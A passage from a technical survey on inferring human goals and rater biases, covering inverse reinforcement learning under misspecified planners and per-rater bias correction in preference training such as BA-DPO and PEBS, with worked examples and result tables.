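Demonstrations alone do not settle whether the demonstrator wants something or wants to avoid it. We can start with the reward function and planner that seem most reasonable together, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse it back before planning. The new pair predicts the same behaviour and takes only slightly longer to write down.

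These results depend on a programming language in which such small operations are short, and one could contrive a language in which they are not. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to contain a lot of detail about human bias, such as why anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a person's judgment, seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument from reversed signs does not depend on this conjecture.

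They conclude that analysts need "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone does not supply these beliefs, and neither do comparisons from raters who share a bias.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that even a very small mismatch between the assumed planner and the real one can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), assuming perfect optimality is not robust to any kind of mismatch, while assuming Boltzmann rationality is robust to several.

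### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether fairly weak assumptions would be enough. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, which rules out explanations with a separate planner for each environment. This still leaves the reversed-sign explanation, so they also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the analyst knows the demonstrator's goal in some of the tasks.

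They represented the planner with a neural network whose structure imitates value iteration but whose weights can change to fit a bias. When they knew some of the goals, they trained the network to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour on those tasks. They then kept the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the behaviour on the other tasks. When they knew none of the goals, they first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal planners, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator.

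The simulated demonstrators moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations, and the method with known goals used 7,000 of these to learn the planner. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann planner, without adapting it to the demonstrator. The table shows the percentage of the maximum true reward that someone would collect by planning perfectly for the inferred reward. The bottom row averages Shah and colleagues' results for the five biases without noise.

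| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn bias, some goals known | Learn bias, no goals known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Sophisticated, with noise | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 |
| Myopic, with noise | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Underconfident, with noise | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
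| Average of the five without noise | 86.4 | 74.8 | 86.5 | 86.6 |

Knowing some of the goals helped a lot with the two time-inconsistent demonstrators, somewhat with the myopic one, and not at all with the other two. When no goals were known, learning the bias was hardly better than assuming Boltzmann noise for the noisy demonstrators (an average of 84.7% against 83.6%) or assuming optimality for the noiseless ones. The main advantage of learning the bias was that the analyst did not need to know in advance whether the demonstrator was noisy.

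Using a neural network instead of an exact planning formula lowered the reward more than the demonstrators' biases did. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact formula led to 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the network trained on known goals led to 86.9%. The exact formula still averaged 95.3% on the five biased demonstrators without noise, even though it modelled none of their biases. Shah and colleagues suggest that a wrong assumption can do so well here because an analyst can work out where the best square is if the demonstrator eventually reaches it, and going there is enough for a high score.

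One of their checks shows the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described, which is that a model can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about the goal. When the researchers adjusted the planner and rewards together without first training the network on optimal behaviour, it became better at predicting what demonstrators would do after the walls had moved. For an optimal demonstrator, its accuracy was 72.4%, up from 63.6% with that training. But the rewards it inferred led to only 2.6% of the maximum reward.

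The method also assumes that one planner produced all the demonstrations. If a myopic person supplied half of them and an overconfident person the other half, a single network would have to fit a blend of the two. An analyst who knew the source of each demonstration could train a network for each person, but few people would supply anything like 8,000. Grouping people by bias would reduce the number needed from each, but the analyst would first have to find the groups. Shah and colleagues note that people have different rules of thumb for different kinds of tasks, so even one person may not plan the same way everywhere.

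### When a known bias helps

Chan and colleagues asked how much an analyst with an exact model of a demonstrator's bias could learn about the reward. They simulated demonstrators in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions and calculated the probability of each function given the behaviour. For every kind of irrationality except loss aversion, at least one level of severity revealed more about the reward than optimal behaviour did. Many other levels, especially the extreme ones, revealed less than optimal behaviour.

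The fork shows how a bias can help the analyst infer rewards. Suppose the analyst knows that the distant reward is 5 but not whether the nearby reward is 0 or 1. An optimal planner goes right in both cases, so the analyst learns nothing about the nearby reward from its choice. A demonstrator who looks only two steps ahead has a reason to go left only if that reward is 1.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of a car merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and otherwise merged. Identifying one of four equally likely reward functions takes the answers to two yes-or-no questions. The three-step driver's behaviour provided about as much information as one of those answers, and the seven-step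 driver's provided almost none.

The benefit depends on knowing the bias. Chan and colleagues found that treating biased demonstrators as merely noisy sometimes gave worse results than ignoring the demonstrations. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong severity, or confusing two forms of myopia (a fixed horizon and a low discount factor), was often much better than assuming noise.

But those two forms are closely related, and confusing two less similar biases could be much more misleading. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an analyst who blamed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

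Chan and colleagues' warning does not necessarily conflict with the 95.3% that a wrong planning formula achieved in the earlier experiments, because the two studies mostly measured different things. Shah and colleagues measured the reward collected, which can be high even if the analyst finds the best square and gets everything else wrong. Chan and colleagues mainly measured the probability assigned to the true reward function, which penalizes confident mistakes.

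Researchers are still adding to the list of biases they can model. For example, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) deals with biases that arise from what people pay attention to while they plan.

### Treating bias as noise

A simpler option is to keep the Boltzmann model and fit beta to the person. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, did this by first giving people tasks with known goals. In simulations, they compared the fitted beta with a default of 1 and with an exact model of the bias. Fitting beta improved the inferred rewards when demonstrators were myopic or cared mainly about the best moment of an experience. It did not help when they were optimistic, and even where it helped, the exact model was often much better.

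Fitting beta helps because it limits how much the analyst learns from mistakes. If all the calibration tasks were like the fork and the demonstrator went left every time, the best-fitting beta would be 0, and the analyst would ignore that person's choices. Setting beta too high does more harm than setting it too low. Suppose a demonstrator chooses an option two points worse than the best one. Under the true reward function, a Boltzmann model with a beta of 1 gives that choice a probability of at most 14%. With a beta of 5, the limit is 0.005%, so a single mistake can almost rule out the true reward function.

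Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people in a grid where slippery movement made demonstrations difficult. Each person worked towards five goals, and the researchers fitted beta on four of the goals before inferring the fifth. Fitting beta improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people found easy.

As with the length-biased rater, a fitted beta doesn't capture the direction of a person's errors, and the same value applies to their good and bad choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticizes methods that set one level of rationality for a whole situation, because they give less weight even to people who avoided the bias. It proposes a level that depends on the response.

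### A separate reward error for each demonstrator

IRLEED, short for *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025), is a per-rater model for demonstrations. It assumes that everyone shares one true reward function r, but that demonstrator i acts on a distorted version, r + εᵢ, with noise level βᵢ:

P(demonstrator i takes action a in state s) ∝ exp(βᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)),

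where Qᵢ is the score calculated from the distorted reward. The method starts with a guess at all the unknowns and repeats four steps:

1. Calculate how each demonstrator would behave under the current estimates, and compare this with the recorded behaviour.
2. Change each person's εᵢ to reduce the difference.
3. Change the shared reward r to reduce the differences across the whole group, giving more weight to people with a higher beta.
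4. Lower a person's beta if the predicted behaviour earns more than the recorded behaviour by that person's own distorted reward, and raise it if it earns less.

IRLEED captures the direction of a person's error as well as its size, because εᵢ can be positive for one thing and negative for another. But behaviour alone does not determine these errors. Suppose one demonstrator acts as if a square were worth 3 and another as if it were worth 5. The true value could be 4, with errors of −1 and +1, or it could be 2, with errors of +1 and +3. Noise levels are ambiguous too, since only the product βᵢ(r + εᵢ) affects the predictions. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the solution is not unique and add a penalty for large errors. If both demonstrators are equally noisy, the penalty favours a true value of 4. If the square is really worth 2, their shared bias becomes part of the estimated reward.

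Their grid experiments avoided most of this difficulty by drawing each demonstrator's errors at random around zero. Across 121 combinations of noise and error, IRLEED's behaviour earned 30.3% more reward on average than that of a standard method that treats all demonstrators as one. The advantage was largest when demonstrators had large reward errors but little noise, which suggests that modelling the direction of errors was useful.

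In two Atari games, Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of a trained AI player with recordings of skilled people. IRLEED scored 17% higher on average than a method that ignored who had supplied the data, and 41% higher than an earlier method that modelled noise but not reward errors. But the human recordings differed in colour and timing from the game the AI system played, so IRLEED may have scored higher because it handled this mismatch better, not because it handled human bias better. They checked the inferred rewards only in the grid experiments, and they give no guarantee that IRLEED estimates rewards better than standard IRL.

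IRLEED also models every bias as a mistaken reward, so its predictions can fail when the environment changes. It could explain the myopic demonstrator's choice at the fork by assigning the distant reward a value of 1 instead of 5. If someone moved that reward to two steps away, the demonstrator would see it and go right. IRLEED would calculate its value as only 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and predict another left turn.

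### A hidden limit on planning

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, model limited planning directly. They assume that a person runs a sensible planning procedure but stops early, after a number of steps they call the inference budget. An analyst does not observe the budget, so the model adds up the possibilities:

P(action a in state s) = Σₜ P(budget t for this person or group) × P(a in s | reward, budget t).

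The analyst looks for the reward function and distribution of budgets that make the recorded actions most probable. This is practical for procedures that improve an answer step by step, because one run up to the largest budget also gives the answers for all smaller ones.

Jacob and colleagues first tested the model on simulated routes through mazes with five exits, using demonstrators with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The model recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of actions exactly, against 20% for a Boltzmann model, whose noise estimates did not differ significantly across the five demonstrators. However, the researchers had generated the routes with the same model they then fitted. They attribute the remaining prediction errors to the inferred rewards, which suggests that the budgets were easier to recover than the rewards.

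The second test used 948 games in which one person described a colour so that another could pick it out from three. The budget counts how many times a speaker reasons about what the listener will understand. A speaker with a budget of zero might call a colour "purple", while one who notices another purple nearby might call it "blue". The researchers grouped the players into six levels of success. In the model, the least successful were purely literal speakers, and the more successful were a mixture of literal speakers and speakers who considered the listener. The model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, barely more than a Boltzmann version (83.9%) or a model in which everyone spoke literally (83.3%).

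In chess, the budget was the number of positions a search procedure examined before choosing a move. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. A model that gave each rating group its own budget predicted 44.17% of moves, compared with 43.64% for a model that gave everyone the same budget and 43.77% for one that varied a different search setting between groups.

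The inferred budgets therefore fit what one would expect of stronger and weaker players, though they add little to predictive accuracy. But neither human test required the model to infer people's goals, since those of the speakers and chess players were already known. For chess, the researchers had also already trained the part of the model that evaluates positions. They defined the groups in advance too, by success, rating or difficulty.

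The analyst sets the type of error by choosing the planning procedure, and the budget measures the degree of that error. Unlike beta, the budget predicts which mistakes a person will make, such as missing a reward that is too far away. It does not represent someone who plans far enough ahead but is overconfident.

### Using imperfect experts to narrow the possible rewards

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach that avoids modelling how people make mistakes. It looks for all the reward functions that fit the behaviour instead of choosing one. The method needs one optimal expert and a known limit on how much worse each of the other experts performs. For example, a racing team might have a champion and several less experienced drivers whose abilities it already knows.

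Suppose the champion takes route A, another driver takes route B, and they drive identically afterwards. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, the champion's choice shows only that A is worth at least as much as B, which leaves half of all possible pairs of values. If the team knows that the other driver loses at most 0.2, then A is worth at most 0.2 more than B, which leaves 18% of the possible pairs.

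An imperfect expert helps only by acting differently from the champion while performing nearly as well. A driver who copies the champion adds nothing, and neither does one whose limit is too loose. Rare actions also provide little information. If the second driver took route B only one time in ten, a limit of 0.2 on the average loss would allow B to be up to 2 points worse than A. The scale already caps the difference at 1, so the limit would tell us nothing new about B. Estimating the set of possible rewards can also take many more demonstrations when the experts rarely choose some actions.

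In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) removed the need for an optimal demonstrator. They keep only the reward functions under which each demonstrator's performance is within a declared distance of the best possible.

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and Kim and colleagues prove a condition under which it must shrink. They scale the rewards so that the total across all combinations of state and action is 1. Suppose earlier demonstrators used 20 combinations between them, and a new one spends 30% of the time on others. One possible explanation of the earlier behaviour is that each of those 20 combinations has a reward of 1/20 and all others have a reward of 0. Under that explanation, the new demonstrator loses 0.3/20 = 0.015. A declared limit below 0.015 therefore rules it out.

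With enough varied demonstrators, the method can identify rewards that make the best behaviour optimal, even if no demonstrator came close to it. This requires that, for every seriously wrong reward function, at least one demonstrator would exceed their declared limit. Kim and colleagues also constructed cases in which giving each demonstrator a separate beta leaves a fixed error, while their method's error can be made as small as one likes. Methods that maximize the probability of the recorded behaviour tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes.

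These two methods use the degree of each person's error without identifying its type. The same limit on error can apply to a myopic driver and an overconfident one, although their actions rule out different rewards. A reward function that gives everything the same value passes every test, so Kim and colleagues need an additional rule to choose a useful one. The limits have to come from outside the demonstrations. If a developer says that someone is within 1% of the best possible performance when the real gap is 5%, the method will discard the true reward function.

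## Can each rater's bias be estimated from comparisons?

With enough votes, an analyst can work out how much more one rater favours long answers than another does, but not how much the raters favour them on average. Ferrara and colleagues prove this for Bias-Adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), their 2026 method that gives each rater a bias term. That average, like the limits on demonstrators' errors, has to come from outside the data.

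### How the bias term changes training

The developer first declares an attribute that a program can detect in an answer. For length, this means having at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer in the pair. BA-DPO then adds rater k's leaning θₖ to the Bradley-Terry model. If δ(A) is 1 when answer A has the attribute and 0 when it does not, then

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ[δ(A) − δ(B)]).

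When both answers have the attribute, or neither does, the bias cancels and the vote depends only on quality. When only A has it and the answers are equally good, a rater with θ = 1 picks A 73% of the time. If A is one point worse, the same rater still picks it half the time.

The formula comes from BARP, an earlier model for ranking items from comparisons. In one test of BARP, crowd workers looked at photographs of two people whose ages the researchers knew and judged who was older. BARP estimated each worker's gender bias from the votes alone. Workers with an estimated tendency to see men as older made more mistakes when the woman was older. Workers' estimated bias had no apparent relation to their mistakes on pairs of people of the same gender.

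BA-DPO puts the same term into DPO, which infers an answer's score from how much training has changed its probability:

r(A) = λ log[π(A) / π₀(A)] + a constant for the prompt.

Here π₀(A) is the probability of A under the reference model, the language model before this stage of training, and π(A) is its probability under the current model. The number λ, which papers on DPO usually call β, sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The constant cancels when the formula subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Since the bias term is separate from the language model, the developer trains only one model and can discard the θs afterwards.

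The bias term changes how much each vote affects training. Suppose rater k chose answer W over answer L. Let u = r(W) − r(L) be the current score gap and b = θₖ[δ(W) − δ(L)] the part of the vote that bias explains. Each training step then makes W more likely relative to L in proportion to σ(−u − b), the probability the model gave to the opposite vote, so a surprising vote has more effect than an expected one. The table gives the weights when the current scores are equal and the rater has θ = 1.

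| Vote | Weight in DPO | Weight in BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| For the longer answer | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| For the shorter answer | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Between answers of similar length | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the answers are equally good, this rater picks the longer one 73% of the time. BA-DPO gives the frequent votes for the longer answer a weight of 0.27 and the rarer votes for the shorter one a weight of 0.73, so they cancel on average (0.73 × 0.27 = 0.27 × 0.73). DPO gives both kinds of vote a weight of 0.5, so the votes push the model toward longer answers with an average weight of 0.73 × 0.5 − 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.23.

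### What two raters' votes determine

Suppose two raters judge the same pair, a long answer and a short one, so many times that their habits are certain. Rater 1 picks the long answer 88% of the time and rater 2 picks it 50% of the time. The log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], are 2 and 0. If d is the long answer's real advantage in quality, the model requires

d + θ₁ = 2 and d + θ₂ = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives θ₁ − θ₂ = 2, so the votes determine the difference between the raters' biases. But d can take any value, as long as both biases change to match.

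| Real advantage of the long answer | θ₁ | θ₂ | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | Rater 1 favours length and rater 2 is unbiased |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | The raters have opposite biases |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | Rater 1 is unbiased and rater 2 favours brevity |

Every row predicts votes of 88% and 50%, so no number of votes on this pair can rule any of them out. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because each new pair of a long and a short answer has its own unknown quality gap. An analyst can still add 1 to every gap and subtract 1 from both biases without changing any prediction. Pairs of answers with similar lengths show how those answers compare in quality, but they don't reveal anything about length bias.

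Ferrara and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of raters and pairs. In any best-fitting solution, adding a constant c to the score of every answer with the attribute and subtracting c from every rater's bias leaves the fit unchanged. Rater k's bias can be written as θₖ = θ̄ + εₖ, where θ̄ is the shared bias and εₖ is the rater's deviation from it. The votes determine every εₖ but not θ̄. In the example, the deviations are +1 and −1 in all three rows.

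The proof requires raters to share pairs. If rater 1 judges one pair and rater 2 judges a different one, the equations become d₁ + θ₁ = 2 and d₂ + θ₂ = 0, and subtracting them no longer isolates the difference in bias. The raters don't all have to judge the same pairs, but a chain of shared pairs has to connect them, and in each of those pairs exactly one answer must have the attribute. Random assignment usually achieves this. Even with enough overlap, if a rater picks the longer answer every time, the estimate of θ grows without limit because a larger θ always fits those choices better.

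### Choosing the shared level

To train a model, the developer has to choose one of these equally good solutions. Ferrara and colleagues describe two ways to choose, which they call anchors.

One anchor is the reference model. The developer assumes that the votes are no reason to use the attribute more or less often than the reference model did, so the raters' entire shared preference for or against the attribute counts as bias. If the two answers in the example differed only in padding, this assumption would select the first row. If the reference model already overuses the attribute, this anchor won't correct the overuse.

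The other anchor is a target rate. Suppose a model signs 96.7% of its letters with a woman's name and the developer wants 50%, so the log-odds of a woman's name must fall from 3.38 to 0. With λ = 0.1, the developer subtracts 0.34 from the score of every answer signed with a woman's name and adds 0.34 to every rater's bias toward those names. This brings the model to the 50% target without changing the predicted votes. The method works for names because 50% is a defensible target. Length has no obvious fair value, since some questions need long answers.

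A few votes from raters known to be unbiased would also show which row of the table is correct. If rater 2's bias were known to be zero, for example, only the first row would remain. Ferrara and colleagues suggest this but do not test it. The developer would still need a way to know which raters are unbiased.

The choice is normative because every option fits the votes equally well, so predictive accuracy can't be used to choose between them. The right option depends on the raters' role, as does whether a developer should treat a single vote as a mistake. Declaring an attribute is a similar decision, because it treats a preference for that attribute as something to remove.

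### Simulated raters with known biases

Ferrara and colleagues simulated raters with biases they had chosen, to check whether BA-DPO recovers those biases correctly. They took 7,177 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and added a signature to the end of most answers. The first names came from lists used in discrimination research, and each was coded as a woman's or a man's and as black or white. In about a fifth of the pairs, the two answers were identical except for the name. Even with these pairs, it is possible to estimate only the sum of a rater's bias and any real value of the name.

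Sixty simulated raters, in three classes of 20, cast four votes on each pair. All three classes favoured women's names by about one point on average. On black-coded names, the class averages were about +2.6, −0.3 and +1.1. Raters varied within each class, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The researchers trained two language models, one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, and measured the probability each model gave to the two kinds of name when signing an answer.

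| | Women's names, 0.5B model | Black-coded names, 0.5B model | Women's names, 8B model | Black-coded names, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.8% | 51.7% | 46.5% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 96.4% | 99.1% | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| BA-DPO with one bias for everyone | 54.9% | 60.8% | 49.2% | 55.5% |
| BA-DPO with a shared bias and deviations | 54.2% | 59.5% | 49.1% | 55.2% |

DPO turned a moderate bias in the votes into a nearly universal pattern in model behavior. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of that shift. The researchers also tried a mixture method on the smaller model, but it put 54 to 58 of the 60 raters in a single class instead of recovering the three classes.

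The estimated biases had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones for women's names and 0.98 for black-coded names. Correlations this high mean that the raters are in nearly the right order, but the estimates can still be the wrong size. For black-coded names, the estimated class averages were 1.90, −0.22 and 0.83, about 25% to 35% closer to zero than the true values. One likely reason is that the language model captured only part of the difference in quality between answers. The rest looks like noise, which makes every bias look smaller.

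The estimates were still good enough to predict how each rater would vote on new pairs. On pairs where the name's racial coding differed, the smaller model predicted 75.2% of votes correctly with individual biases, the same as with the true biases, compared with 64.9% with one bias for everyone. For the class that leaned against black-coded names, individual biases raised accuracy from 50.0% (chance) to 69.0%. However, this is a favourable test because each rater cast over 400 votes and the simulation used the same formula as the model.

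Individual deviations barely changed the trained language model, as the last two rows of the table show. The model writes an answer without knowing which rater will judge it, so it cannot favour women's names for one rater and avoid them for another. Only the shared bias can affect what it writes. That effect is large, but the votes do not determine the shared bias. They determine only the individual deviations, which are still useful for predicting votes or finding unusual raters.

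The developer also has to declare every attribute that matters. When the researchers declared only the gender of the name, the smaller model still gave black-coded names a probability of 98.6%. The correction for women's names also removed only 28% of the shift, instead of about 90%. The undeclared bias led the model to sign mostly with black women's names, which raised the share of women's names.

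In the main experiments, the researchers started all biases at zero instead of setting the shared bias explicitly. They gave the biases a much higher learning rate than the language model so that the bias terms would absorb the raters' shared leaning before the model did. The result is therefore sensitive to training settings. In one check on the smaller model, quadrupling the language model's learning rate reduced the share of the shift that was removed from 93% to 72% for women's names and from 84% to 55% for black-coded names. The estimated shared bias for women's names hardly changed (0.68 and 0.67), but the language model had learned part of the bias before the bias term could grow.

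Setting a target rate directly also worked, after some adjustment. After DPO, the researchers trained the smaller model further on its own answers, using a fixed offset and no votes. The offset from the formula brought the rates for women's names and black-coded names only to about 75%. The researchers then calibrated a larger offset on one run and applied it to the others, reaching averages of 50% for women's names and 47% for black-coded names.

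### Real raters and answer length

MultiPref has no planted biases to recover. Ferrara and colleagues used 30,847 non-tied votes from its 227 raters and declared length as the attribute. The table gives the average length of the trained models' answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| | 0.5B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | 310 |
| DPO | 385 | 378 |
| BA-DPO with one bias for everyone | 341 | 344 |
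| BA-DPO with a shared bias and deviations | 335 | 347 |
| R-DPO, which adds a fixed penalty for length | 311 | 317 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening that DPO caused. Nobody knows whether half is the right amount, because longer answers are sometimes better. Some of the remaining lengthening may come from pairs in which the longer answer was less than 1.5 times as long as the other. These pairs account for about 40% of votes, and the model counts any preference for length in them as quality.

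The researchers therefore also measured how well each trained model's scores predicted new votes. After DPO, the smaller model did 12.6 percentage points better on pairs that differed in length than on the rest, which suggests it had learned the raters' preference for length. BA-DPO reduced this gap to 1.9 points with one bias for all raters and to 0.1 with deviations. In the larger model, the gap fell from 9.5 points to 3.4 and 4.6, respectively. R-DPO removed more of the lengthening but overcorrected, leaving a gap of about −4 points in both models.

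A small gap in accuracy between pairs that differ in length and other pairs doesn't show that a model has learned to judge quality. In a similar set of runs with the smaller model, DPO's scores predicted 64.0% of votes on pairs that differed in length but only 52.1% on the others. When the researchers used BA-DPO to remove the effect of length, the figures were 52.6% and 51.6%, only slightly better than chance.

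Those runs also included a version with a separate bias for each rater and no shared term. It can represent the same biases as the version with a shared bias and deviations, but it removed 17% of the lengthening instead of 54%. Each separate bias changes only when its own rater's votes come up, so the average moves slowly and the language model learns the preference for length first. Randomly reassigning the votes to raters gave almost the same result (16%). The share removed therefore depends partly on the training method, so it does not measure how much of the raters' preference for length was a mistake.

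The size of a bias in the votes does not predict its effect on the trained model. MultiPref's raters favoured answers with headings, lists and other Markdown formatting about as strongly as they favoured long ones. DPO made answers much longer but changed the use of formatting by less than the variation between training runs.

Attributes such as length also explain only part of people's choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) estimated how features of an answer affected people's ratings in the first turn of a conversation. Longer answers got higher ratings, and this held in later turns too. But the first-turn estimates correctly predicted only 54.8% of 17,908 later preferences (chance is 50%). The later choices were between two answers from the same model, which probably made them harder to predict.

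Ferrara and colleagues checked individual estimates only for the simulated raters. MultiPref's raters cast an average of 136 votes, about 80 of them on pairs that differed in length. For a rater with θ = 1, an estimate from 80 votes on equally good answers would have a typical error of 0.25 if the quality gaps were known. With ten votes, the error would be 0.71, nearly as large as the differences between simulated raters of the same class. BA-DPO has no penalty that pulls such uncertain estimates toward the average.

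### Individual parameters from a few judgments

Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, added such a penalty to a small model of expert judgments. Eight clinicians scored the possible answers to 57 questions about psychiatric triage and documentation from 0 to 100. The researchers turned the scores into comparisons and fitted

P(expert a prefers option i to option j) = σ(gₐ + hₐ[r(i) − r(j)]).

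The slope hₐ works like the rationality parameter beta. The penalty pulls each slope toward 1 and each offset gₐ toward 0, using these fixed values in place of a group average estimated from the data. The answer the question's writer considered best was always among the model's top three, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry model sometimes ranked it last of five. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that this is not an ideal measure.

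They say that the extra parameters can capture an expert's tendency to accept fewer answers. But the offset does not depend on what the options are like. If the analyst enters the same two options in the opposite order, the offset keeps the same sign, so it favours whichever option comes first. The comparisons also do not record strictness, because an expert who scores two options 80 and 60 produces the same comparison as one who scores them 40 and 20.

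A rater's strictness doesn't affect which of two answers they prefer, because it lowers both scores equally. It matters when a developer combines scores from different people, since a 60 from a strict rater may indicate a better answer than a 70 from a lenient one. Estimating strictness requires the original scores, not just the comparisons.

### Partial pooling of rating scales

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates how each person uses a rating scale. PEBS, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, starts with a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons in PRISM. It then assumes that rater j's score for an answer, from 0 to 100, is

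score = aⱼ × r(answer) + bⱼ + noise.

The slope aⱼ is the number of points the rater adds for each extra unit of reward. The offset bⱼ measures leniency. If the analyst centres the reward model's scores on zero for each rater, bⱼ is that rater's average rating.

PEBS fits a line to each person's ratings and then applies partial pooling to the slope and the offset separately:

final estimate = ω × the rater's own estimate + (1 − ω) × the group average, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

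τ² is the variance of the true values across raters, and V is the variance of one rater's estimate due to limited data. The weight ω is close to 1 when raters differ a lot or the rater has supplied many ratings, and close to 0 when raters differ little and the rater has supplied few. The method is "empirical" because it estimates τ² from the data by taking the variance of the raters' separate estimates and subtracting the part that sampling error would produce.

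In PRISM, Raj estimates τ² as 115.7 for the offset, so raters' true offsets typically differ from the average by 10.8 points. Individual ratings vary around the fitted line by 23.5 points, so V = 23.5²/n for a rater with n ratings. Suppose someone's ratings have so far averaged 20 points below the group's.

| Number of ratings | ω | Final estimate of the offset | Typical error of the rater's own average | Typical error with partial pooling |
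|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.51 | 10.2 points below the group | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 16.1 points below | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 18.3 points below | 3.3 | 3.2 |

With five ratings, the rater's own average is barely more accurate than using the group average for everyone, which has a typical error of 10.8 points. Combining the two, which is called partial pooling, reduces the error to 7.5. After 50 ratings, partial pooling makes almost no difference. The same formula could apply to length bias, θ. If a rater's ten votes suggest θ = 2, the group average is 1 and raters vary by 0.8, the pooled estimate would be about 1.6.

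Raj tested PEBS by predicting held-out ratings from 1,394 PRISM raters. A single line fitted to all raters had a root-mean-square error of 25.52 points. Fitting each rater a separate line without pooling reduced this to 23.73, and PEBS reduced it to 23.33, 8.58% below the single line's error. Most of the gain therefore came from treating raters separately, and the rest came from pooling.

PEBS began to outperform the single line at five ratings per person, while separate lines needed 20 to match the single line. With about three ratings per person, PEBS did worse, so Raj recommends using the single line until a rater has given five ratings.

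The gain was smaller in stricter tests. It was 7.55% when PEBS predicted people's later ratings from their earlier ones, and 5.88% when it predicted ratings in conversations it had not used. In the test on unused conversations, a method that assigns people to learned prototypes had a larger gain, 8.13%.

Nearly all of the gain came from the offset. Pooling the offset alone reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for the slope alone. The offset helped even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they no longer matched the answers. In PRISM, PEBS mostly learns that some people give higher ratings than others, and we can infer little from that about the kinds of answer they favour.

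PEBS also made predictions worse for 392 raters (28.1%). An unusually harsh person who has rated only a few answers looks the same as a typical person with a short run of low ratings, and partial pooling moves both toward the average. Raj recommends a separate check on such raters when a decision depends on people with extreme views.

### Why better calibration leaves rankings unchanged

PEBS cannot change which of two answers a rater is predicted to prefer, as long as that rater's slope is positive. Suppose the reward model gives two answers scores of 1 and 2. For a rater with a slope of 5 and an offset of 40, the predicted ratings are 45 and 50. For a rater with a slope of 15 and an offset of 60, they are 75 and 90, so both raters are predicted to prefer the second answer. Only one of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope, and accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with or without PEBS.

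This also means PEBS cannot correct a length bias. It uses only the reward model's score and the rater's identity, so if the reward model ranks the longer answer first because it gives too many points for length, PEBS keeps that order for every rater. BA-DPO can correct the order because its bias term depends on which answer is longer.

Calibration can still affect training, because DPO and other methods respond to the size of a score gap as well as its direction. On held-out pairs, PEBS improved the average fit of the Bradley-Terry model by 5.7%, although the fit for the typical pair hardly changed. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. But subtracting one of a rater's scores from the other cancels the offset, so differences in slope seem a more likely cause.

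PEBS barely reduced error on MultiPref, where people recorded preferences on a five-point scale. Raj's formula predicted a 17.96% reduction, but the actual reduction was 0.47%. Raj attributes the gap to such coarse ratings breaking the method's assumption that scores follow a bell curve.

One offset per person may also be too simple. Psychometricians call a rater's harshness severity and often estimate it with Rasch models, in which a response depends on the rater's severity and the item's properties. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fitted such a model to hate-speech labels from people and language models, adding a term for each combination of rater and item. The language models interpreted the severe items in the rubric more literally than people did but applied the overall label "hate speech" more broadly. A single severity score would average over these two differences.

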